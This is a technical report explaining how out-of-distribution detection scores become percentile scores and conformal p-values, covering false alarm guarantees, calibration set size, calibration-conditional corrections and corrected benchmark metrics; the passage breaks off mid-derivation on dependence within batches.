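# Percentile scores and conformal p-values for detecting out-of-distribution inputs without labelled shifted data

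## From a detection score to a percentile and a conformal p-value

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution a machine-learning model was trained on. Inputs that do come from it are in-distribution (ID). For example, a classifier trained on one hospital's scans may receive scans from another hospital's machine, or one trained only on pictures of cats and dogs may receive a picture of an airplane. The classifier still returns an answer, often a confident one. Developers therefore add a detector so that the system can abstain or refer the input to a person.

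Most detectors compute a single number from the input, the detection score, and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. A higher score means a more anomalous input. (Many papers use the opposite sign, so this report reverses the sign of their scores.) The score has no natural unit, so a user can't interpret a score of 17 without knowing how often ordinary inputs score 17 or more. The user can estimate this without any shifted examples by setting aside some ordinary inputs and scoring them. A new input's percentile score is the share of these ordinary inputs that score lower than it does. The share that score at least as high becomes, after a small correction, a conformal p-value, which comes with a proven limit on the rate of false alarms.

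### Scores and calibration data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common families of score for trained classifiers. One family uses the classifier's confidence. The network's last layer produces a raw number for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that sum to one. The largest is the maximum softmax probability. One minus this value rises as the classifier becomes less confident, and *Learn then Test* (2021) treats it as the obvious OOD score before moving to a refinement called ODIN, which first perturbs the image slightly because this tends to raise the top softmax value more for ID images than for OOD images.

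The other family of scores measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. These features are the network's internal description of the input, taken from its penultimate layer. A simple score in this family is the distance to the K-th nearest training example. The Mahalanobis distance, another popular score, measures how far the features lie from the nearest class centre, scaled to account for the spread of the data.

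Besides the model and the score, the method needs a calibration set of n ID examples that were not used to train the model or build the score. These examples need no class labels, because the score depends only on the input, though some methods keep the labels and compute a percentile within each class. Conformal methods are better known for producing sets of plausible labels. The basic recipe for that in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) does need labels, because its calibration score is one minus the softmax value of the true class. The detector's calibration set also contains no OOD examples, real or simulated. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) calls a detector unsupervised when it uses only ID data, even if the underlying classifier learned from labelled images.

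Somebody still has to vouch that the n examples are ID. This is a form of supervision, in effect a single label for the whole set, and it can't be calculated from the scores. It also determines what counts as OOD. If a driving company calibrates only on daytime images, a night scene is OOD for that detector, even if driving at night is ordinary for the drivers.

### The two definitions

Write $S_1, \dots, S_n$ for the calibration scores and $s$ for the score of a new input. The percentile score and the conformal p-value are

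$$F_n(s) = \frac{\#\{i : S_i < s\}}{n}, \qquad p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

The percentile score $F_n$ runs from 0 to 1. Suspicious inputs have percentile scores near 1 and p-values near 0. The score and the p-value determine each other, because $p = (1 + n(1 - F_n))/(n+1)$.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) explains the correction. If the true distribution of ID scores were known and continuous, the probability that an ID input scores at least $s$ would be an exact p-value. It would be uniform between 0 and 1 for ID inputs, so flagging everything below 0.05 would flag 5% of them. The true distribution is unknown, and the share of calibration scores in the tail only estimates this probability. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator accounts for the estimation, and is equivalent to counting the new input as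 a member of its own reference group.

If there are 99 calibration scores, with no ties, and two of them exceed the new input's score, the uncorrected tail share is 2/99, about 0.020, and the conformal p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. If none exceeds it, the tail share is 0 and the p-value is 0.01. A tail share of 0 would mean that an ID input can never score that high, which 99 examples cannot show.

### Why the false alarm rate is at most t

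The guarantee depends on exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the guarantee doesn't require independence. Balls drawn from an urn without replacement are also exchangeable, although each draw affects the next. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) informally describes exchangeability as the condition that no observation occupies a privileged position.

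Suppose that the n calibration scores and the score of a new ID input are exchangeable, and for the moment that no two are equal. Let R be the rank of the new score among all n + 1 scores, ordered from highest to lowest, so that R = 1 means the new score is the highest. Exactly one score has each rank r. Swapping any two scores leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so all n + 1 scores are equally likely to have rank r. Hence R equals r with probability 1/(n + 1), for every r from 1 to n + 1.

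Exactly R − 1 calibration scores lie above the new one, which makes the p-value R/(n + 1). It is at most t when R is at most t(n + 1), and the number of places that satisfy this is t(n + 1) rounded down. Therefore

$$P(p \le t) = \frac{\lfloor t(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le t.$$

A user who flags every input with a p-value of at most t will flag an ID input with probability at most t. This bound holds for any score distribution, model architecture and n. With n = 99 and t = 0.05, the false alarm rate is exactly 5%. With n = 50, it is 2/51, or 3.9%, because 5% of the 51 possible ranks is 2.55, which rounds down to 2.

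Tied scores are common in practice, for instance when a classifier is so confident on many images that the computer stores the same softmax value for all of them. The p-value counts every tied calibration score as if it were higher than the new one, so ties can only raise it. The bound still holds. If each tie were broken at random, the new score's place would again be uniform on 1 to n + 1. The p-value is never smaller than that place divided by n + 1, so it falls below t no more often. Statisticians call such a p-value super-uniform, or conservative. Counting ties this way makes the test somewhat less sensitive. In the example with n = 99, three calibration scores tied with the new one would raise the p-value from 0.03 to 0.06. A smoothed p-value counts only a random fraction of the ties and is exactly uniform again. Kaur and colleagues tried both versions on their detector and got essentially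 the same results.

The scoring rule must treat the calibration inputs and the new input alike. Developers therefore fit it on separate data, because a rule fitted on the calibration examples may give them unusually low scores, which breaks their symmetry with the new input. The rule may still use randomness. The score in *iDECODe* adds up a model's errors under several random transformations of the image, such as rotations. Kaur and colleagues prove that the p-values stay uniformly distributed provided each input, calibration or new, gets its own independent draw of transformations.

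### What the correction buys, and what it costs

How much does the "+1" matter? For a user who flags whenever the uncorrected tail share is at most t, the same rank argument gives a false alarm rate of

$$\frac{\lfloor nt \rfloor + 1}{n+1},$$

which can exceed t, though never by more than 1/(n + 1). With a thousand calibration points and a threshold of 0.05 hardly anyone would notice. With 99 points and a threshold of 0.001 the uncorrected rule flags every input that beats the whole calibration set, which happens to 1% of ID inputs, ten times the intended rate.

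At that threshold, the conformal p-value never flags an input, because its smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), here 0.01. A threshold of 0.001 needs at least 999 calibration points before any input can be flagged, however unusual it is. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that a small calibration set reduces power. Their software can replace the counted ranks with a smooth estimate of the score distribution, which allows arbitrarily small p-values. The finite-sample guarantee then no longer holds, because p-values below 1/(n + 1) are extrapolated from a fitted curve.

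The guarantee is marginal, meaning that its probability is averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. Bates and colleagues interpret this as a guarantee that holds on average across many researchers who each collect their own calibration data. A researcher with an unlucky calibration set can therefore have a false alarm rate above t.

A p-value of 0.03 does not mean the input has a 3% chance of being ID. If 10,000 inputs are all ID, a threshold of 0.05 will flag up to 500 of them on average, all wrongly. How many flags are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are and how high they score, and the calibration set gives no information about either.

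### Order and AUROC

Converting a detector's scores to percentiles preserves their order, except that it can create ties. An input with a higher score never gets a lower percentile or a higher p-value than an input with a lower score. Two inputs whose scores fall between the same neighbouring calibration scores receive the same percentile, and all inputs above the highest calibration score receive a percentile of 1. A detector that ranks OOD inputs badly therefore still ranks them badly after the conversion. Angelopoulos and Bates make a similar point about prediction sets, noting that the guarantee holds for any score, even random noise, but that the usefulness of the sets depends on the score. With a noise score, a p-value threshold of 0.05 flags about 5% of ID inputs and about 5% of OOD inputs.

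Researchers usually measure the ranking by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Computing the AUROC requires OOD examples, so researchers use it to evaluate detectors rather than to calibrate them.

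AUROC and percentile score are closely related, and biostatisticians have long used the relation. Pepe, Longton and Janes (2009), in *Estimation and comparison of receiver operating characteristic curves*, treat a blood marker for a disease as the score, healthy controls as the reference group and patients as the cases to detect. They standardise each patient's value to a percentile among the controls. The usual estimate of the area under the curve is then the average of the patients' percentiles. The same holds for OOD inputs. With m OOD scores $T_1, \dots, T_m$ and no ties,

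$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \#\{i : S_i < T_j\} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} F_n(T_j).$$

The left side counts the pairs in which the OOD input has the higher score, and grouping the pairs by OOD input gives the percentiles. When ties occur, each percentile must include half the share of calibration scores equal to $T_j$. Suppose the calibration scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and three OOD inputs score 2.5, 4 and 5. Their percentiles are 0.5, 0.875 and 1, with a mean of about 0.79. The OOD input has the higher score in nine of the twelve pairs and ties in one, so counting the tie as half gives the same value, 9.5/12.

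Because the AUROC is an average, two detectors with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of OOD inputs at a given false alarm rate. Suppose one detector places every OOD input at exactly the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, and another places 90% of OOD inputs above all calibration scores and 10% below all of them. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but at a false alarm rate of 5%, the first detects nothing and the second detects 90%. Pepe and colleagues object to the area as a main summary on similar grounds, since patients do not arrive in pairs of one sick and one healthy. They prefer to fix a tolerable false alarm rate and measure the share of cases the test detects. In terms of p-values, this is the share of OOD inputs whose p-value is at most t.

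### The 95% threshold

Much of the OOD literature uses a percentile rule without calling it one. *In or Out?* (2023) describes the usual practice of choosing the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then reporting the share of OOD inputs that it accepts by mistake. Accepting 95% of ID inputs means flagging the 5% with the highest percentile scores. The conformal version differs only by the correction. With 100 calibration points and no ties, flagging every percentile score of 0.95 or more gives a marginal false alarm rate of 6/101, or 5.9%, while flagging every conformal p-value of 0.05 or less gives 5/101, just under 5%.

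The standard figure is the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", often FPR95, but its meaning varies because papers differ on which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, treats ID as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of OOD images the detector misses when it raises false alarms on 5% of ID images. Its headline result is a fall in this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, for a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small images of animals and vehicles) and tested against TinyImageNet. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same convention. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch a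 given share of the OOD examples.

An FPR95 of 20% can mean that a detector misses 20% of OOD inputs while flagging 5% of ID inputs (ID as the positive class), or that it flags 20% of ID inputs while missing 5% of OOD inputs (OOD as the positive class). *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) reports that papers citing one another switch between these conventions without saying so. Setting the OOD-positive threshold requires OOD examples, so someone without a sample of the shift can use only the ID-positive one. AUROC avoids the ambiguity because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

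### Where the method comes from

The underlying statistics are older than machine learning. Bates and colleagues connect their p-values to tolerance regions, which they trace back to Wilks, Wald and Tukey. A tolerance region is a set, computed from a sample, that contains at least a chosen share of the population with a chosen confidence, for example 80% with 99% confidence. A detector that flags whatever falls outside such a region therefore has a known limit on false alarms.

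Conformal prediction grew out of work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998. A year later, Craig Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk gave it the p-value form that most people now use. The method tests each candidate label for a new example by measuring how strange the example would look with that label, and it keeps the labels that pass.

In 2011, Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman applied the test to the example itself and called the method conformal anomaly detection. As Kaur and colleagues describe it, the original version adds the new example to the training set and recomputes every score relative to the enlarged set, which takes a lot of computation when the score comes from a large model. The inductive version of 2015 splits the data once into training and calibration sets and uses the p-value defined above.

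Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, score each point by the distance to its K-th nearest neighbour among n ordinary points, then compute the share of ordinary points whose own distance is at least as large. In one demonstration, they used 200 ordinary points from a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, set K to 6 and flagged every point with a share below 0.05. The flagged region closely followed the exact contour that theory prescribes. Their share has no "+1", and the same ordinary points serve as both the neighbours and the comparison set, so the false alarm guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds as n grows without limit. Later work, including *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (2015), trains a function to reproduce the nearest-neighbour ranking with less computation.

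Zhao and Saligrama also prove that their rule is asymptotically optimal, meaning that no other rule with the same false alarm rate detects more anomalies. The proof assumes that anomalies come from a mixture of the ordinary distribution and a known density, which in the simplest case is uniform over the whole space.

### No guarantee of detection

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that if a test scores a single input and the score discards some information about that input, there are shifts that the test detects no more often than it raises false alarms. A single number computed from an image discards information in this way.

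Their proof constructs the shift by keeping the frequency of every score value in the ID distribution but changing which inputs produce each value. The new distribution differs from the ID distribution but has the same distribution of scores, so a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs also flags 5% of the new ones. For example, a natural score for a throw of a fair die is the probability of the face shown, which is 1/6 for every face. A loaded die that always shows three produces exactly the same scores, so a detector that sees one throw and looks only at this score cannot tell the two dice apart, even with perfect knowledge of the fair die. Another score could catch the loaded die, for instance by flagging every three, but it would miss a die that always shows four.

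Real detectors come close to this worst case even on shifts not designed to defeat them. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's internal representation placed the dogs among the cats. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537. Because AUROC equals the mean percentile, the dogs' mean percentile among the ID images was about 54.

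A score can also do worse than chance. A deep generative model estimates how probable an image is, and a natural OOD score rises as that probability falls. Zhang and colleagues recount that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so the average house number has a percentile score below 0.5. The p-values remain valid, because validity concerns only the ID inputs.

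Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems for learning OOD detection and give conditions under which learning is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap, detection is not always learnable from any number of ID samples, because a finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions. It becomes learnable if a gap of known minimum width separates the two regions, or if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. They think it plausible that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

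That is a reasonable explanation of the benchmark results, but it does little to help a user who does not know which shift to expect. Li and colleagues took the features of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept only 32 directions of variation, computed from ImageNet combined with one OOD dataset, ImageNet-OOD. The Mahalanobis distance then detected ImageNet-OOD better, but it detected two other datasets, one of textures and one of plants and animals, significantly worse.

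## One calibration set used for many inputs: the SVHN experiment

The marginal guarantee averages over many possible calibration sets, but a deployed detector usually has only one and uses the same threshold for thousands or millions of inputs. If the calibration scores happen to be unusually low, the threshold will be too low, and the detector's false alarm rate will stay too high no matter how many inputs it processes.

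Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, measured the size of the error on real images. Their ID data was the extra set of Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which contains about 530,000 images of photographed digits, and they used no OOD images. They split the extra set into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images. For each one, they computed the p-values of the remaining 520,000 or so images and recorded the share with a p-value of at most 0.1. Every such image is a false alarm, so this share closely estimates the false alarm rate that a user of that calibration set would get.

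The 53 rates scattered around 0.1. In theory, they should follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters 1,000 and 9,001. Its standard deviation is 0.003, so about 95% of calibration sets of this size should give a false alarm rate between 0.094 and 0.106. Novello and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to the 53 rates, and the fitted parameters were very close to the theoretical ones.

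*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that the finite sizes of both the calibration set and the test set affect such measurements. The calibration set determines the true rate, and the test set adds noise to the measured rate. With 520,000 test images, this noise is only about 0.0004, a seventh of the spread between calibration sets. With 10,000 test images, the noise would be as large as that spread, and the histogram would be wider than the Beta distribution.

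The paper's p-value formula has its inequality reversed. Higher scores are more anomalous in the paper, but the formula counts the calibration scores at or below the new score, so the most anomalous inputs would get the largest p-values. The paper's later formula linking p-values to false alarm rates agrees with the usual definition. The error doesn't affect the prediction for SVHN, because the lowest tenth of the ranks behaves like the highest tenth.

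### Why the false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution

Suppose the calibration scores $S_i$ are independent draws from a continuous distribution, and let $G(s)$ be the probability that an ID input scores at least $s$. Then the values $U_i = G(S_i)$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest scores give the smallest values.

Let $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, where $\alpha$ is the p-value threshold. A new input has a p-value of at most $\alpha$ when at most $\ell - 1$ calibration scores are at least as high as its own, which means that it scores above the $\ell$-th highest calibration score. Once the calibration set is fixed, the probability that an ID input does this is $G$ evaluated at the $\ell$-th highest calibration score, which is $U_{(\ell)}$, the $\ell$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers.

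For $U_{(\ell)}$ to fall in a tiny interval around $u$, one of the $n$ numbers must fall in the interval, $\ell - 1$ must fall below it and $n - \ell$ above it. Counting the ways to assign the numbers to these places gives the density

$$f(u) = \frac{n!}{(\ell-1)!\,(n-\ell)!}\, u^{\ell-1}(1-u)^{n-\ell},$$

which is the density of the Beta$(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$ distribution. Its mean and variance are

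$$\frac{\ell}{n+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\ell\,(n+1-\ell)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}.$$

The mean of the distribution is the marginal false alarm rate from the rank argument. The marginal guarantee controls only this mean, while the tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs (*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026).

The result doesn't depend on the score's distribution, so any continuous score would have produced the same kind of histogram on SVHN. The derivation requires independent draws, though the marginal bound needs only exchangeability. Ties between scores can only lower the false alarm rate.

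### How large a calibration set needs to be

With 99 calibration examples and a threshold of 0.05, $\ell$ is 5 and the false alarm rate follows Beta(5, 95), which has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. Because the average is exactly 5%, some calibration sets must give a higher rate, and about 44% do. More worryingly, about 2.5% give a rate above 10%. A team with such a set would raise more than 100,000 false alarms on a million ID inputs when it expected 50,000. With 999 examples the distribution is Beta(50, 950), the standard deviation falls to about 0.007, and a rate above 10% practically never occurs.

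Small thresholds vary less in absolute terms but more in relative terms. The standard deviation divided by the mean is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. The threshold sits at the $\ell$-th highest calibration score, and $\ell$ is about $n\alpha$, so only the few scores in the tail matter. For 999 calibration examples:

| P-value threshold | Rank of the calibration score that sets it | Standard deviation of the false alarm rate | Relative to the mean |
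|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100th highest | 0.0095 | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 50th highest | 0.0069 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 10th highest | 0.0031 | 31% |
| 0.001 | highest | 0.0010 | 100% |

Bates and colleagues give similar examples for calibration sets of 1,600 points. At a threshold of 0.1, fewer than 1% of sets have a false alarm rate above 0.12. At a threshold of 0.01, about 3% have a rate above 0.015, which is 1.5 times the intended rate.

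The Beta distribution also gives the calibration size needed for a chosen tolerance. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) computes this size from the inverse of the distribution function. A user who flags p-values of at most 0.05 and wants to be 90% sure that the true false alarm rate is at most 0.06 needs roughly 800 calibration examples. With a threshold of 0.01 and the same relative tolerance, which allows a true rate of up to 0.012, the user needs about 4,300.

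Even large projects can end up with small calibration sets. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) consider models that stand in for expensive engineering simulations. An aircraft designer may want a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft, and some regions have little data. They argue that a guarantee about average behaviour is much less relevant here, and they replace it with a probability statement about the single predictor the engineer has.

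Randomising p-values removes the gaps between their possible values, which are wide when $n$ is small. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, tested whether this helps on simulated scores, drawn from a standard normal distribution for ID inputs and from the same distribution shifted up by 1.5 for anomalies. They fixed one calibration set of 50 scores and one of 500, and flagged p-values of at most 0.05. With the set of 50, randomisation raised the detection rate from 37% to 42%, close to the 44% that a user who knew the true distribution would get. With the set of 500, the detector flagged 5.7% of ID inputs whether or not the p-values were randomised. Randomisation moves a p-value by at most $1/(n+1)$, while the calibration error at a fixed threshold shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation does not generally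 replace a larger calibration set.

### Correcting for an unlucky calibration set

A user who needs only one threshold can use the Beta distribution to correct for an unlucky calibration set. The user picks a small probability $\delta$, then lowers the threshold until the false alarm rate stays within the target with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, calls this the Small-Sample Beta Correction and applies it to sets of predicted labels, where the error rate follows the same distribution.

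With a target of 5% and $\delta = 0.1$, the correction lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.041 for a detector with 1,000 calibration examples, and to 0.02 for one with 99. With fewer than 45 examples, no threshold works, because even the highest calibration score has more than a 10% chance of lying below the true 95th percentile.

This correction covers one threshold that the user fixes in advance. Someone who compares several thresholds, or picks one after seeing the results, needs a guarantee for all of them at once. The calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues provide it. An adjusted p-value $\tilde p$ for an ID input satisfies

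$$P\Big( P(\tilde p \le t \mid \text{calibration set}) \le t \ \text{ for all } t \Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The inner probability is over the new input, and the outer one is over the random draw of the calibration set. If many teams each collected their own calibration data, at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of them could expect a valid false alarm rate at every threshold.

Bates and colleagues construct these p-values from an upper envelope for the uniform order statistics. They look for increasing numbers $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that

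$$P\big(U_{(1)} \le b_1, \dots, U_{(n)} \le b_n\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

and replace each marginal p-value $i/(n+1)$ by $b_i$. (A p-value of 1 stays at 1.) To see why this works, take any threshold $t$ and let $i$ be the largest index with $b_i \le t$. Flagging adjusted p-values of at most $t$ is the same as flagging marginal p-values of at most $i/(n+1)$, which has a false alarm rate of $U_{(i)}$. As long as the envelope holds, $U_{(i)} \le b_i \le t$. One event of probability at least $1 - \delta$ therefore covers every threshold.

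Many envelopes satisfy the condition, and they differ in where they are tight. Only small p-values lead to flags, so a good envelope stays close to the marginal p-values at the low end. The Simes version takes its name from a generalised form of an inequality by the statistician R. J. Simes:

$$b_i = 1 - \delta^{1/k} \left( \frac{(n+1-i)(n-i)\cdots(n-i-k+2)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)} \right)^{1/k}.$$

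Bates and colleagues set $k = n/2$, which keeps the adjustment tight for small p-values but makes most adjusted p-values in the upper half equal to 1. The smallest adjusted p-value is $1 - \delta^{2/n}$, or about $2\log(1/\delta)/n$. The guarantee is exact for any $n$.

The asymptotic version adds a margin proportional to the standard deviation of each order statistic:

$$b_i = \frac{i}{n} + c_n(\delta)\, \frac{\sqrt{i(n-i)}}{n\sqrt{n}},$$

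where $c_n(\delta)$ is a constant that grows extremely slowly with $n$. This version is tighter for moderate p-values, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large $n$.

The Monte Carlo version takes the lower of the Simes curve and an asymptotic curve at each point. A search shifts the asymptotic curve until simulated uniform samples stay below the combined curve with probability $1 - \delta$, which takes a few seconds even for 10,000 calibration points. The combined curve follows the Simes curve for very small p-values and stays near the asymptotic curve for larger ones. The method does not rely on large $n$.

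An older and simpler envelope comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which adds the same margin everywhere: $b_i = i/n + \sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. For $n = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formulas give these adjusted p-values:

| Marginal p-value | Simes | Asymptotic | DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (the smallest possible) | 0.0046 | 0.0040 | 0.040 |
| 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
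| 0.100 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.139 |

In their preprint, Bates and colleagues report the DKW value for the smallest p-value as "more than 0.1", but their formula gives $0.001 + \sqrt{\log(20)/2000}$, which is about 0.040. Their argument still holds, because 0.040 is almost nine times the Simes value. The DKW margin suits the middle of the distribution, where order statistics vary most, but is far too wide at the low end.

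Novello and colleagues applied the Simes adjustment to SVHN with 10,000 calibration images. The marginal p-values were too optimistic at some small thresholds, while the adjusted ones were conservative at every threshold.

### Corrected benchmark scores

Researchers who compare detectors also estimate false alarm rates from a finite ID sample, so their published results depend partly on chance. Novello and colleagues therefore apply the envelope to the benchmark metrics. They treat OOD as the positive class, so their false positive rate is the false alarm rate. They then raise the measured rate at each threshold to its upper bound. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true rate is at or below this bound at every threshold.

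The conformal AUROC is the area under the ROC curve when the corrected false alarm rate replaces the measured one on the horizontal axis. The conformal FPR95 is the corrected false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD examples. The corrected metrics are more cautious, which matters when a regulator has to certify a detector, but Novello and colleagues stress that they are not necessarily closer to the truth.

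They recomputed results for 18 detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark for image classifiers. The classifiers had learned CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) or ImageNet-200 (a 200-class part of ImageNet). OpenOOD calls OOD datasets "near" or "far" according to how much they resemble the training data. With the Monte Carlo envelope and $\delta = 0.01$, some of the results, in percent, were:

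| Detector and data | AUROC | Conformal AUROC | FPR95 | Conformal FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, CIFAR-10, near | 90.7 | 89.7 | 34.5 | 36.7 |
| Maximum softmax, CIFAR-10, near | 87.7 | 86.6 | 53.6 | 55.8 |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100, near | 58.8 | 56.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, ImageNet-200, far | 93.5 | 92.3 | 26.5 | 29.7 |

Across all detectors and datasets, the correction lowered the AUROC by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. Novello and colleagues note that new methods often claim the state of the art by a fraction of a point. On far OOD data for CIFAR-10, for example, the two best detectors differ by 0.04 points. A correction larger than the gap doesn't quite show that the ranking is noise, because both detectors are tested on the same ID images. An unusually easy sample tends to raise both scores, so the difference between them can be more stable than either score.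 The best detector in each column of the AUROC table remained the best after the correction. The correction covers only the sampling of ID images, so the uncertainty from the finite OOD sample remains.

On ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark with many small datasets, the corrections were much larger, even with the weaker setting $\delta = 0.05$. For the isolation forest, which isolates points with random splits, the corrections lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.70 on a dataset of gamma-ray telescope events, from 0.70 to 0.54 on hepatitis patients, and from 0.51 to 0.31 on speech recordings. The 0.31 is a cautious lower estimate from a small sample, so it does not mean that the detector ranks worse than chance.

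A few of the ADBench figures look like calculation errors. On the musk dataset, one detector drops from an AUROC of 1.00 to 0.22, while another drops only from 0.95 to 0.85. The envelope is an increasing function of the measured rate, so a detector that separates the two classes perfectly should keep the highest corrected area on its dataset. The software probably computed the area incorrectly from a curve with very few distinct points.

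### What the stronger guarantee costs

Calibration-conditional p-values are larger than marginal ones, so a detector that uses them flags fewer OOD inputs. The loss is moderate when inputs are tested one at a time and the calibration set is reasonably large. With 1,000 calibration examples, a target of 5% and $\delta = 0.1$, a detector using the Simes envelope flags inputs with marginal p-values up to 0.033, compared with 0.041 for the single-threshold correction and 0.05 for no correction. In Deng and Fu's normal model, these thresholds detect about 37%, 41% and 44% of OOD inputs. With 99 calibration examples, even the single-threshold correction reduces the detection rate to about 29%.

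Bates and colleagues show that with $k = n/2$, the Simes envelope's effective threshold stays at least a quarter below the nominal one, however large the calibration set size $n$ becomes. The effective thresholds of the asymptotic and Monte Carlo versions approach the nominal threshold as $n$ grows, so the Monte Carlo version is the better default for a single test.

The loss can be much greater when a procedure acts only on very small p-values, as procedures that test many inputs together often do. In one set of experiments, Bates and colleagues limited the false discovery rate (the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged) to 20%. The Monte Carlo adjustment reduced the detection rate from 98.1% to 98.0% on space shuttle sensor readings, from 68% to 61% on credit card fraud, and from 42% to 10% on handwritten digits. In return, it lowered the false discovery rate for users with unlucky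 calibration sets. On the digits, a tenth of the calibration sets gave a rate of about 27% or more without the adjustment and 17% or more with it.

*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) reports an even sharper trade-off in simulations with batches of 1,000 inputs and a false discovery limit of 10%. With 1,000 calibration examples, marginal p-values detected 56% of anomalies on average, but the false discovery rate exceeded the limit for 31% of calibration sets. The Simes adjustment cut that share to 2% or less, but it also cut detection to 5% with $\delta = 0.2$ and to 0.1% with $\delta = 0.1$. With 5,000 examples, detection was 61% without the adjustment, 52% with $\delta = 0.2$ and 48% with $\delta = 0.1$. Much of the difference arises because the smallest adjusted p-value shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 0.0046, too large for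 many of the thresholds that the procedure uses.

The adjustment is most justified when a limit on false alarms must hold for one particular device and calibration data are expensive to collect. If a missed OOD input does more harm than a false alarm, the adjustment's loss of detection may be a greater danger than extra false alarms. Many teams can afford to collect more unlabelled calibration examples, and increasing the number from 1,000 to 5,000 in these simulations improved both the marginal and the adjusted results.

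A team can also estimate the false alarm rate that its particular calibration set produced. Zwart recommends fixing the rule on the calibration data and then auditing it on a separate sample. For a detector, this sample consists of fresh ID inputs, and the number of false alarms among them follows a binomial distribution. If the detector flags 100 of 2,000 such inputs, an exact 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is about 4.1% to 6.0%.

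## Testing a batch of inputs against the same calibration set

Detectors often receive inputs in batches, such as a day's card payments or all the scans from one clinic. A user may want to know whether a batch contains any OOD inputs, or which of its inputs a person should check. Both tasks mean combining many p-values, and the standard methods for this often assume that the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values from the same calibration set are dependent, even when the inputs are independent.

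### Dependence through the calibration scores

If the calibration scores happen to be low, every input in the batch outscores more of them than it should, so all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues point out that the p-values are independent only for a given calibration set, but valid only on average over calibration sets.

They also calculate how strong the dependence is. Take two ID inputs and n calibration examples, with no tied scores. All orderings of the n + 2 scores are equally likely. The two p-values are equal when no calibration score lies between the two inputs, and this can happen with either input on top. Two different p-values, by contrast, determine which input scores higher. Counting the orderings gives

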